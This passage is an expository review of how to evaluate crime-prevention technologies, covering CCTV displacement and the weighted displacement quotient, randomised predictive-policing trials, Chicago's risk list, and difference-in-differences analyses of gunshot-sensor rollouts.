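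Gill and Spriggs concluded that CCTV "cannot be deemed a success". This is reasonable for the programme as a whole, which cost a lot and produced only one clear reduction in crime. For individual schemes, the evidence is often too weak to show either success or failure. On Northern Estate, recorded crimes fell from 112 to 101, but the interval for the RES ran from 0.78 to 1.90, which is consistent with anything from a 28% increase to a 47% reduction.

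The cameras may also have changed how much crime was recorded. In South City, a police officer sat in the control room on Friday and Saturday nights and sent colleagues to incidents, and recorded public order offences rose. Some of the rise was probably disorder that the police would otherwise have missed. Surveys of victims avoid this problem because they don't depend on the police noticing a crime. Gill and Spriggs surveyed residents or visitors in 12 areas, and in eight of them a smaller share reported being a victim after the cameras arrived. But the fall was larger than in the comparison area in only four, and the difference was never statistically significant.

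### Crime that moves

Even if cameras reduce crime in the target area, they may not reduce it overall. Displacement happens when an intervention moves a problem to another place, time, method or target. For example, when European car makers had to fit electronic immobilisers to new cars, some thieves turned to older cars without them. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite, an improvement that spreads to places or people the intervention did not cover. For example, a thief who doesn't know which streets are on camera may avoid the whole neighbourhood.

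Researchers look for displaced crime by counting crimes in a buffer zone around the target area. Gill and Spriggs drew buffers up to a mile wide, stopping at barriers such as railway lines, and divided them into rings a third of a mile wide. Burglary fell by 13 offences on Northern Estate and rose by 13 in the nearest ring. Gill and Spriggs attributed the rise to the cameras, but 13 was only 11% of the burglaries in that ring, and a change of that size could easily be chance.

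The evidence of displacement was better on Eastcap Estate, where it happened inside the target area. Vehicle crimes fell by 23 within 100 metres of a camera and rose by 15, or 94%, in the parts of the estate farther away. Finding this required crime locations accurate to about a metre, which many of the police forces did not supply.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It compares the change in the buffer with the change in the target area, after dividing both by the count in a separate comparison area. With A for the target, B for the buffer and C for the comparison area,

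WDQ = (B after/C after − B before/C before) / (A after/C after − A before/C before)

Suppose that crimes fall from 100 to 80 in the target area and rise from 80 to 84 in the buffer, while the comparison area stays at 200. Then

WDQ = (84/200 − 80/200) / (80/200 − 100/200) = 0.02 / −0.10 = −0.2

The target area had 20 fewer crimes and the buffer had four more, so a fifth of the gain was displaced to the buffer. A quotient of −1 would mean that the whole gain was displaced, and anything lower would mean that the two areas together were worse off. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, meaning that the buffer improved too. These readings apply only if the target area improved relative to the comparison area. Otherwise there is no gain to displace, and the sign of the quotient is misleading. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C*, part of an American guide for police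 analysts, therefore includes separate measures of the change in the target area, with and without the comparison area.

The same organisation's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* has a worked example that adds the reductions in the target and buffer areas. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while the comparison area rose from 308 to 318. Multiplying the earlier target and buffer counts by 318/308 gives expected counts of about 214 and 184. The target area therefore had 104 fewer crimes than expected and the buffer 27 fewer, for a total of 131. The total is often more useful than the quotient, since a city wants to know how many crimes the project prevented.

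A quotient doesn't show its own uncertainty, which can be very large. If crimes are independent events, the change in the buffer from 80 to 84 has a 95% interval from about −21 to +29. Even if the reduction of 20 in the target area were known exactly, the quotient could be anywhere between about 1.1 and −1.5. The project could therefore have had about twice the benefit seen in the target area, or it could have increased crime overall.

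### Why the buffer cannot also be the comparison area

Neighbouring streets are often the most similar ones available, but using them as the comparison area gives a wrong estimate of the counterfactual if the cameras affect crime there. In the earlier example, suppose that all 20 crimes moved to the buffer, which rose from 80 to 100, so the cameras prevented nothing overall. An analyst who used the buffer as the comparison area would conclude that crime in the target area would have risen by a quarter without the cameras, to 125, and that the cameras had cut it by 36%. If more crime had moved to the buffer, the estimated reduction would have been even larger.

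Diffusion of benefits causes the opposite error. If crime in the buffer fell from 80 to 72, the analyst would expect 90 crimes in the target area instead of 100, and would credit the cameras with an 11% reduction when the true figure was 20%. The displacement quotient cannot reveal either error, because its numerator is always zero when the buffer (B) is also the comparison area (C).

The solution is to use three zones, with a comparison area far enough away that the cameras don't affect it. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020) did this in Medellín, Colombia, in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*. They divided much of the city into squares 70 metres wide. The target area was the squares within 120 metres of a working camera, which was as far as operators could see clearly. Squares between 120 and 300 metres away were the buffer, and those farther away were the comparison area.

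Medellín's officials picked all 587 sites together, then installed cameras at 448 of them between May 2013 and April 2015. The order depended on permits, power connections and other practical matters, not on which sites had the most crime. Gómez and colleagues used only squares within 500 metres of one of the 587 sites, and compared changes in squares with and without a camera as installation went on. Many of the comparison squares were close to sites that officials had also picked because of their crime, so regression to the mean should be less of a problem than in a comparison with ordinary streets.

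Reported crime fell by 19% in the target squares. It fell by 26% within 60 metres of a camera and by 14% between 60 and 120 metres, as one would expect if the cameras caused the drop. There was no clear change in the buffer.

The city did not hire more people to watch the new cameras, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69. The number of arrests near the cameras did not clearly change. Gómez and colleagues therefore think the cameras worked by deterring offenders. Cameras that hardly anyone was watching still seem to have reduced crime, which is a reason to be cautious about the review's finding on live monitoring.

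In *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, Munyo and Rossi (2018) studied cameras on 277 of the 10,868 street segments in Montevideo, Uruguay. Crime fell by 19% relative to streets that would get cameras later, and by 30% relative to all other streets. Munyo and Rossi suspect that the first figure is too low, because the streets waiting for cameras were close to those that had them and may have benefited too. But regression to the mean could also explain the gap between the two figures. Streets picked for cameras had more than twice as much crime as the others, and comparing them with ordinary streets does not remove the effect of choosing high-crime streets.

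Munyo and Rossi used police districts outside the capital as a comparison area that the cameras could not affect. Relative to those districts, thefts and robberies fell by 20% in the districts with cameras and by 18% in the parts of Montevideo without any. They interpret the 18% as diffusion of benefits, which is hard to accept because the cameras covered less than 3% of the city's street segments. Anything else that reduced crime in the capital but not in the rest of the country would give the same result. During those years the police were hiring, raising pay and retraining officers, and they had increased patrols in the areas with cameras. A distant comparison area avoids displacement but is less similar to the target area, which may have been the larger problem in Montevideo.

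### Can small studies see displacement?

Most reviews have found that displacement is far from inevitable. It was uncommon in the evaluations that Piza and colleagues collected, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 interventions aimed at particular places and found signs of displacement in about a quarter and of diffusion in another quarter. One exception is a study of cameras in the Stockholm subway by Gómez and colleagues. Crime fell by 25% at stations in the city centre, but they report that most of the property crime moved outside the stations.

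Critics doubt that most studies could have detected displacement. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It is usually lower for the buffer than for the target area. Gómez and colleagues give the example of a square with two crimes a month. If both crimes move to the eight squares around it, each gains an average of a quarter of a crime a month, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. Diffusion of benefits is just as hard to detect, so low power doesn't by itself mean displacement is more common than it appears.

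Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, make this criticism of research on hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the streets with the most crime. The median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Many studies looked for displacement only one or two blocks away, and some measured it after the extra policing had ended. Among the nine studies with more than 15 comparison sites, six reported diffusion and three displacement. Blattman and colleagues accept that this favours diffusion, but they think the combined evidence is still consistent with a lot of displacement.

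Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger experiment. From 1,919 street segments with security problems, the city randomly chose 756 to receive more police patrols for eight months in 2016, raising patrol time from 92 minutes a day to about 169. It also randomly chose 201 segments for better street lighting and cleaning, and 75 segments got both. To look for displacement, they used police records for nearly 78,000 other segments within 250 metres of the experimental ones.

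The lottery did not make the buffer streets comparable with the rest, because a street in a dense, high-crime district will be close to some treated street in almost any draw, while an isolated street rarely will. Blattman and colleagues therefore simulated the lottery many times to find out how large a difference would appear by chance if the extra patrols and services had no effect.

Their best estimate was that the two measures prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, but that the city as a whole had about 800 more, a rise of 2%. Neither figure was statistically significant. In the published version, Blattman and colleagues (2021) conclude that they can rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

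The experiment is weaker evidence of displacement than it appears from these numbers. If the total rose by 800 while the treated streets had 100 fewer crimes, the surrounding streets must have had about 900 more, or nine for every one prevented. Displacement only moves crimes that would have happened anyway, so it can't account for that many. More likely, a tiny error in the estimate for each street became a large one when added up over tens of thousands of streets.

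The 2% limit also doesn't rule out a useful local effect. The 1,919 streets had about a fifth of the city's reported crime, and a little under half of them got extra patrols or services, so the treated streets had roughly a tenth of the city's crime. A 20% fall in crime on those streets, with no displacement, would have reduced the city's total by only about 2%.

The clearest result was the statistically significant difference between property crimes, which rose by 990 when added up in the same way, and violent crimes, which fell by 177. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who finds police on one street will try another, while someone kept from a fight may calm down. If that is right, buffers matter most in studies of theft, including theft of and from vehicles, for which the case for CCTV is strongest. Gill and Spriggs did not have detailed enough crime data to draw a buffer around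 the Hawkeye car parks, so nobody knows how many thieves moved on to cars parked in the surrounding streets.

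## Randomised trials of predictive policing

Bogotá drew lots to decide which streets got extra patrols. This avoids a problem in most of the studies described so far, in which officials put cameras and plate readers where crime was high or had just risen. In a lottery, a street's chance of being picked doesn't depend on whether it has had a bad year or is about to get a new task force, so without the extra patrols, the chosen streets and the rest would have the same expected change in crime. Regression to the mean, the season and national trends affect both groups alike. The groups will still differ by luck, but researchers can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce, which they can't do for differences caused by a police chief's choices.

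Random assignment doesn't control what happens afterwards. Officers may not follow the patrol plan, crime may move from one group to the other, and patrols may change how much crime the police record.

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where offences are likely, so that police can patrol there. A randomised trial can compare the software's map with a crime analyst's map, with similar patrols following each, or it can compare extra patrols in the forecast areas with no extra patrols. A police force deciding whether to buy the software needs the first comparison, because the second mainly measures the effect of the patrols, which might have worked just as well with an analyst's map.

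### The algorithm's map or the analyst's

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, compared two kinds of map in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Their algorithm divides an area into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in square n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ is high in squares that had a lot of crime over the past year. The sum adds a temporary risk for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. On average, each crime triggers θ more, and ω sets how quickly the added risk fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks.

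In three Los Angeles police divisions, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 map squares for every shift. After both had chosen, a random number generator decided which map the officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds of map. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's. The outcome measured was the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles across the whole division.

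The algorithm clearly forecast crime better than the analyst did. The Kent trial tested only accuracy, and nobody sent patrols to the squares. In Maidstone, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8%. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they were 4.7% and 2.1%, with each map scored on days when officers did not have it.

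The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, and *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*, an evidence page from the development bank IDB, repeats this as the measured impact. But the 7.4% comes only from the days with the algorithm's map, not from comparing them with the days with the analysts' map. For those days, Mohler and colleagues fitted a line relating the number of crimes to the minutes that officers spent in the squares. Each extra 1,000 minutes went with about one crime fewer. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the estimated 58 with no patrols in the squares, or 7.4%.

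Officers were randomly assigned a map, but not the amount of time they spent in the squares. They went when they had time, which was less often on days with many calls. Busy days would therefore tend to have more crime and less patrolling even if patrols had no effect. A rough calculation from the published spread of patrol times gives the line the same slope if each extra crime reduced the time spent in the squares by about 20 minutes. Dealing with a burglary can easily take longer than that, though officers would otherwise have spent only part of that time in the squares.

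The slope for the analysts' days was about half as steep and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two slopes was well within the range of chance, so these results don't show that the algorithm's map worked better.

The 7.4% reduction also looks too large for the number of crimes in the squares. Over Southwest's 117 days with the algorithm's map, 4.3 fewer crimes a week would mean about 72 fewer crimes. The algorithm's squares had 38 crimes on those days, and 46 on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map. If the patrols did prevent 72 crimes, nearly all of them would have been outside the squares. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours, so some effect outside the squares is plausible, but this would be a very large one.

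In the randomised comparison, Foothill had 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 and 986, and North Hollywood had 8.7 and 8.9 a day. Across the three divisions, the algorithm's days had about 1% less crime, with a 95% interval from 7% less to 5% more. Deterrence that lasted into the next day could have hidden part of a difference, because an analyst's day often followed an algorithm's day, but Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts only about two hours.

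The authors disclosed in the paper's acknowledgements that two of the seven had founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services, and that three others were on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The random draw came after both maps were finished, so the authors had little opportunity to bias the comparison between days, but they had more freedom in choosing which analysis to put in the abstract.

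### How many crimes a trial needs

The Los Angeles trial recorded about 4,000 crimes, which sounds like plenty. Whether it was enough depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a trial would have N crimes in each group without the system, and the system cuts crime by a proportion r. The expected difference between the groups is rN. If counts vary only by chance, the standard deviation of that difference is √((2 − r)N). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for N gives

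N ≈ 7.85 (2 − r) / r²

| Real fall in crime | Expected crimes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 150 |
| 20% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 6,100 |

A trial needs roughly four times as many crimes to detect an effect half as large. In Los Angeles, the slopes that Mohler and colleagues estimated imply that the algorithm's map would produce about 4% less crime than the analyst's. Detecting that difference would take about 9,600 crimes in each group, and the trial had about 2,000, so it could have missed a real advantage of that size. A police force could still find a 4% reduction worthwhile, since the software also saved each analyst up to two hours a day.

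These are minimum figures, because real crime counts vary more than they would by chance alone. When a trial randomly assigns whole districts, the number of districts also matters. With three in each group, a single unusual district can change the result, however many crimes it has.

Small prediction squares make it even harder for a trial to detect an effect. Predictive policing is appealing because it narrows the search to a block or two for a few hours, but few crimes happen in a block in that time. Taylor, Ratcliffe and Fisher (2020), in *Was the Pope to blame?*, call this "statistical powerlessness". They found it harder to avoid than earlier researchers had thought, even in Philadelphia, a large city with a lot of property crime.

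### Three kinds of patrol in Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested police patrols guided by predictive software, rather than the software's maps themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, officers heard at roll-call which areas the software, HunchLab, had picked for that shift. Another group also had a marked police car that did little except patrol those areas, and a third had an unmarked car instead. The control districts carried on as usual without access to the software. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the companies that owned HunchLab.

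Each day, the software picked three 500-foot-wide squares in each district. Because cars had to drive through the surrounding streets to reach them, Ratcliffe and colleagues also counted crimes in the adjacent squares. They tested the patrols against property crime for about three months in the summer of 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. They then randomly assigned the districts again and tested the patrols against violent crime for three months that winter, from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

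Property crime was 31% lower in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues call this a substantial benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Property crime was slightly higher in the districts with the roll-call briefing and in those with unmarked cars than in the control districts. Violent crime was higher with all three kinds of patrol, by 4% to 56%. None of these differences was significant either.

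The reason is the small number of crimes. Over the whole summer phase, the forecast areas of the five control districts had 68 property crimes in total. By the formula above, a trial with 68 expected crimes in each group would detect a 10% fall only about 9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 22 times as many crimes, or five and a half years at the same rate. In the winter phase, the control areas had only 24 violent crimes.

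Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 68 crimes expected, the observed fall has to be at least roughly a third to be significant. If marked cars really cut crime by 10%, any significant reduction found in a trial of this size would overstate the effect at least threefold.

Even if the 31% reduction was accurate, it represents very few crimes. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), a workshop record, Ratcliffe put the reduction at three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. That took about 700 hours of patrol duty by a dedicated car in each district.

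### Shreveport and the meaning of a null result

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared two kinds of map in 2012, but assigned them to districts instead of days. The department grouped six districts by crime level and drew lots to choose which three would receive forecasts of the blocks where property crime was likely in the next month. Officers on overtime patrolled those blocks. The three control districts also ran overtime operations, but at places where property crimes had recently clustered. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* in 2014.

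Over seven months, property crime fell by an average of 40 offences per forecast district and 24 per control district, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 is about 5% of the expected total. The 95% interval for this effect, calculated from RAND's standard error, runs from a fall of about 36% to a rise of about 27%. RAND calculated that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 30%.

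The districts also delivered the programme unevenly. The monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place. In two districts, officers looked for people with serious criminal records and questioned neighbours after a burglary, while in the third they concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 in the last four. The forecasts changed little from month to month, and some officers said they already knew where the hot spots were.

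During the first four months, crime in the two districts with the most overtime fell by 35% relative to their controls. The drop was statistically significant, but RAND's researchers advised caution because they had run many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Crime in the two groups of districts had also diverged by that much several times in the previous five years.

At one point RAND writes that the lack of a significant difference means the programme "did not reduce property crime". This is a common mistake, which RAND corrects elsewhere in the report by listing low statistical power among the possible explanations. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. The confidence interval shows which other effects they are compatible with. The table gives this interval for property crime in all three trials, with the Los Angeles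 and Shreveport figures calculated from the published results.

| Trial | Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Algorithm's map or analyst's map | −1% | −7% to +5% |
| Shreveport | Forecast map or map of recent crime | −5% | −36% to +27% |
| Philadelphia | Marked car or ordinary policing | −31% | −73% to +78% |

R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, an overview from an American think tank, describes the results of forecasting where crime will happen as mixed, but the trials contradict each other less than that suggests. All three are consistent with either a small benefit or none. The Los Angeles trial makes it unlikely that replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's reduced crime there by 10% or more. The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials leave a wide range of effects possible.

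### Chicago's list of people at risk

Software can also forecast which people are at risk. In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List because a model rated them as likely victims of homicide. The model counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. District commanders were supposed to intervene with the people on their list, but had little guidance on how to do so.

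The police would not allow people to be chosen for the list at random, so Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, built a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with at least one such link. They estimated each person's probability p of being listed from characteristics such as age, arrest record and risk score. They then weighted each unlisted person by p/(1 − p), so that those who most resembled the people on the list counted most. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than that of the listed group (209 against 269), so they also adjusted for this difference.

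This method can balance the groups only on what the researchers can measure. Police staff had used their own intelligence to choose among high-scoring people. If they tended to pick those they considered most dangerous, the listed people would have been at greater risk from the start, which could hide a benefit.

Over the next year, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list as a source of suspects. Those arrests may have solved real shootings, but they don't show that listed people committed more shootings, because the police were giving listed people more attention.

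The finding about deaths has the same weakness as the patrol trials. Saunders and colleagues note that even a person at very high risk might have a 1% chance of being killed in a year. That is about four deaths among 426 people, and no study could reliably tell four deaths from two. The intervention was also limited. More than two thirds of the 48 presentations by police commanders that the researchers observed at management meetings did not mention the list. According to MeriTalk, a news site, the department replied that the study covered its earliest model and did not evaluate the prediction model. That is correct, but the study was meant to test whether using the list reduced violence.

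Citywide homicides were already falling before the list came into use, and the list did not change the trend. The citywide figures could still have made the list look much more effective, because homicides fell by 3.9 a month after it was introduced, a statistically significant drop. Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis with false start dates, up to seven months before and after the real one, and found significant drops for those too.

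### When patrols change the crime figures

Patrols can raise recorded crime, as live monitoring of the cameras probably did in South City. An officer may see a drug deal that nobody would have reported, or a resident may mention a theft because an officer is nearby. In Shreveport, officers believed their extra questioning had made residents more willing to call in tips.

If patrols lead victims to report more offences, police records can hide a real reduction in crime. A government survey cited by The Markup, an American news organisation, found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. Suppose 100 offences happen and the police record 41. If patrols then prevent ten offences but victims report 46% of the remaining 90, the police again record 41, and the patrols appear to have had no effect. Software that learns from those records may also keep sending officers to the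 same streets because officers have been there before.

Patrols change how much crime police record, even in a randomised trial. This matters less when both groups get patrols, as in Los Angeles, because any extra recording should largely cancel out. In Philadelphia, the control districts had no extra patrols, so more recording could have hidden some of the benefit of the marked cars or accounted for part of the rise in violent crime.

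It also helps to choose an outcome whose recording depends little on where police patrol. Drug possession and public disorder are poor outcome measures because police often find these offences themselves. Burglary and car theft are better because the victim usually discovers the crime later and needs a police report for an insurance claim. Police are very likely to record a homicide whether or not they were patrolling nearby, but homicides are usually too rare for a trial. Victim surveys and hospital records of gunshot wounds do not rely on police records.

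### Predictions that nobody acted on

The Markup checked predictions that Geolitica (called PredPol until 2021) made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than 0.5% of them matched a reported crime, and *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains the method.

The journalists obtained 23,760 predictions for February to December 2018. Each specified a type of crime, a box about 500 feet wide and a police shift of more than 11 hours. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses. They also left out 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, because a patrol that deterred a crime would make a correct prediction look wrong. For robbery and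 serious assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions (0.6%) were correct. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%.

These rates are low partly because the software made so many predictions. It produced 80 a day, while Plainfield had 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, or about one a day. If each of those crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

The Markup also calculated the share of crimes that the predictions had anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. Comparing this with the 4.7% that the algorithm's squares captured in Southwest Los Angeles means little, because the share also depends on how much of the city the boxes cover. To account for this, Mohler and colleagues reported that random squares would have captured 1.0% of crimes in Southwest. The Markup judged the Plainfield predictions only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did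 not publish an equivalent figure for random boxes.

Neither percentage measures the effect on crime. Even a poor forecast could be useful if it sent officers to better places than they would have chosen themselves. An excellent forecast doesn't meet that condition if officers were already going to the places it picks, and is then useless. Successful patrols would also lower the hit rate by preventing predicted crimes. To estimate the effect, a study has to compare crime with and without the forecasts in use.

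Plainfield police hardly used the software, so there was little to study. Officials told The Markup that they had never used it to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. Geolitica's website nevertheless quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who wrote that he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, and who described a robbery 10 feet from a prediction. His account of the robbery may well be true, since 20 of the city's 139 robberies and serious assaults that year matched a prediction. But a Plainfield police captain said he was not familiar with the incident and believed the department had rarely, if ever, used the software.

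## Learning from staggered rollouts and withdrawals

Few deployers assign AI systems at random, but many introduce them in some places before others because they can't install them everywhere at once. Deployers also sometimes switch a system off. Researchers can use either change to estimate the system's effect, usually with a method called difference-in-differences.

### Four numbers and an assumption

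Suppose a city puts gunshot sensors in one district but not another, and counts shootings in the year before and the year after.

| District | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sensors | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| Without sensors | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The difference-in-differences is the change in the first district minus the change in the second:

(170 − 200) − (95 − 100) = −25

The sensors prevented an estimated 25 shootings. As in the CCTV studies, the two districts can start at different levels, and anything that changes both by the same amount cancels out.

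The estimate is correct only if shootings in both districts would have changed alike without the sensors, an assumption called parallel trends. If shootings would have fallen by the same number in both districts, the sensors prevented 25. If they would have fallen by the same percentage, the first district would have gone from 200 to 190, and the sensors prevented 20. The relative effect size in the CCTV studies uses percentages. When two places start at different levels and the comparison area changes at all, the two versions of the assumption cannot both be true.

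Researchers can't observe whether parallel trends holds, because it concerns what would have happened without the system, so they check the period before the start date. They plot the gap between the two groups month by month. If the gap was already widening or narrowing, it would probably have kept doing so anyway. A gap that stays flat for years and then shifts soon after the start date is good evidence of an effect. But monthly counts are noisy enough to hide a modest trend, and the check can't detect another change that began in the same month as the system.

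If no single place has a similar history, researchers can combine several untreated places into a synthetic control. This is a weighted average, with the weights chosen so that it follows the treated place closely before the start date. Suppose the treated district had 50, 60 and 55 shootings in three successive years, while district A had 40, 50 and 45 and district B had 65, 75 and 70. Then 60% of A plus 40% of B gives exactly 50, 60 and 55. If A has 42 shootings the next year and B has 68, the estimated counterfactual for the treated district is 52.4.

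The weights normally have to be positive and add up to one, so no weighted average of quieter districts can match the most violent district in a city, which is often where police first put a new system.

### When sites start at different times

Researchers used to rely on a regression with two-way fixed effects to analyze rollouts in several waves. It allows each place its own level and each period its own citywide change, then estimates a single effect for the system. That estimate can be badly wrong if the effect changes over time. In the next example, both districts would have had 100 crimes every year without the system.

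| District | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (system from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| B (system from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The system prevented 10 crimes in A in year 2 and 30 in year 3, and it prevented 10 in B in year 3. Yet the regression estimates an effect of zero, because it averages two comparisons that give −10 and +10. Between years 1 and 2, crimes fell by 10 in A and stayed the same in B, which gives −10. Between years 2 and 3, B started using the system and its crimes fell by 10. The regression compares B with A in that period because A had the system in both years. But crimes in A fell by 20 as the effect grew, so the comparison gives +10, as if the system had increased crime in B. If the system had prevented 10 crimes in each place every year it was in use, crimes in A would have stayed at 90 in year 3 and the regression would have estimated the effect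 correctly.

Newer methods avoid using places that already have the system as comparisons. In the version by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, the effect at time t for places that started at time g is

ATT(g, t) = (change from g − 1 to t in places that started at g) − (change over the same period in places that had not started by t)

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". Researchers calculate it for every wave and month, then average the results. In the example, this gives the correct −10 for A in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because no district was still waiting by then. A rollout that eventually covers everywhere is therefore much better for estimating short-term effects than long-term ones.

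### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and lampposts. Software picks out sounds that may be gunfire and works out where they came from. Staff at the vendor, SoundThinking (formerly also called ShotSpotter), then listen to the recordings, and police get an alert if the staff agree that the sounds are gunfire. Chicago tried the system in about three square miles of the city in September 2012. It expanded the system in ten more phases between February 2017 and May 2018, until the sensors covered 12 police districts and about 60% of the city.

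Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, studied all eleven phases using monthly police data from 2008 to 2019. They compared districts that had just received sensors with districts that had not received them yet, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. They call this a synthetic control design, but they weighted the comparison districts by the estimated probability of getting sensors, much as Saunders and colleagues weighted people who were not on Chicago's list. Their overall results per district were:

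| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal shootings | +0.9 | −0.7 to +2.5 |
| Non-fatal shootings | +2.6 | −2.3 to +7.6 |
| Other serious gun crimes | +0.7 | −6.8 to +8.1 |
| Calls reporting shots | +21 | −90 to +132 |
| Guns recovered | +12.3 | +5.5 to +19.2 |

Connealy and colleagues conclude that the sensors had no effect on shootings but helped police recover more guns. The first conclusion is too strong for fatal shootings. The data are monthly, so the figures in the table presumably are too. The districts with sensors averaged about three fatal shootings a month each, so the interval would run from roughly a quarter fewer to four fifths more. The paper reports the estimate as a rise of 0.78%, which is hard to reconcile with an extra 0.9 fatal shootings a month. Its 11% figure for guns recovered may have the same problem.

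The results for individual phases show the risk of relying on a single district. Across eleven phases and five outcomes, 19 of the 55 estimates were statistically significant, when chance would produce about three. Many pointed in opposite directions. Non-fatal shootings fell significantly in one phase and rose in three others, and gun recoveries rose in six and fell in one. The sensors may have worked differently in different places, but more likely, crime trends in any two districts diverge for local reasons and the intervals for single phases don't fully account for this.

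The increase in guns recovered is more consistent, but gun recoveries mainly measure police activity, and the sensors alone may not have caused the increase. The police opened new support centres for analysing crime data around the time of the 2017 rollout, and Connealy and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could reflect a broader effort to seize guns.

There is also good reason to expect little deterrence, because the sensors are hidden, unlike the cameras in Medellín, and react only after someone has fired. Still, a few studies elsewhere have found large effects. Connealy and colleagues cite studies that found 24% less violent gun crime in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and 46% fewer aggravated assaults with a firearm in Cincinnati, both in much smaller areas than Chicago's. VerBruggen (2025), in a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that many of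 the studies with no significant result have margins of error too wide to rule out a small benefit that would justify the cost.

### Kansas City and the missing calls

In Kansas City, Missouri, the same research project compared street segments covered by sensors with a weighted group of uncovered segments. The covered area had 22% fewer calls reporting shots than the comparison group. Shootings, gun assaults and armed robberies did not change.

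According to SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, Pittsburgh's city controller found that emergency calls had dropped by half since the city's gunshot sensors arrived. People may have fired fewer shots that hit no one, or residents may have stopped phoning because they expected the sensors to alert the police. Calls are therefore a poor outcome measure for a system that replaces them. Shootings with a confirmed victim are a better one, because hospitals and police will usually learn of them whether or not anyone calls.

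Eric Piza, who led the project, summarises its other findings in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. In Kansas City, the typical alert came 93 seconds before the first emergency call about the same gunfire. Officers stopped closer to the reported location and collected more ballistic evidence and guns. But police did not solve a larger share of gun crimes in either city. Officers in the covered part of Kansas City were also over 15% more likely to classify a report of gunfire as unfounded, perhaps because other noises sometimes triggered alerts.

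Piza had also presented the Chicago results to city officials a couple of weeks before the mayor announced that the contract would end. The mayor had promised to end it during his election campaign, and Piza doesn't know how much the results influenced the decision.

### Slower answers to other emergencies

Even if the sensors get police to gunfire sooner, the officers who respond are not available for other calls. Topper and Ferrazares used the Chicago rollout to estimate the effect on calls unrelated to gunfire (*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, *Journal of Human Resources*, 2026). They found that dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

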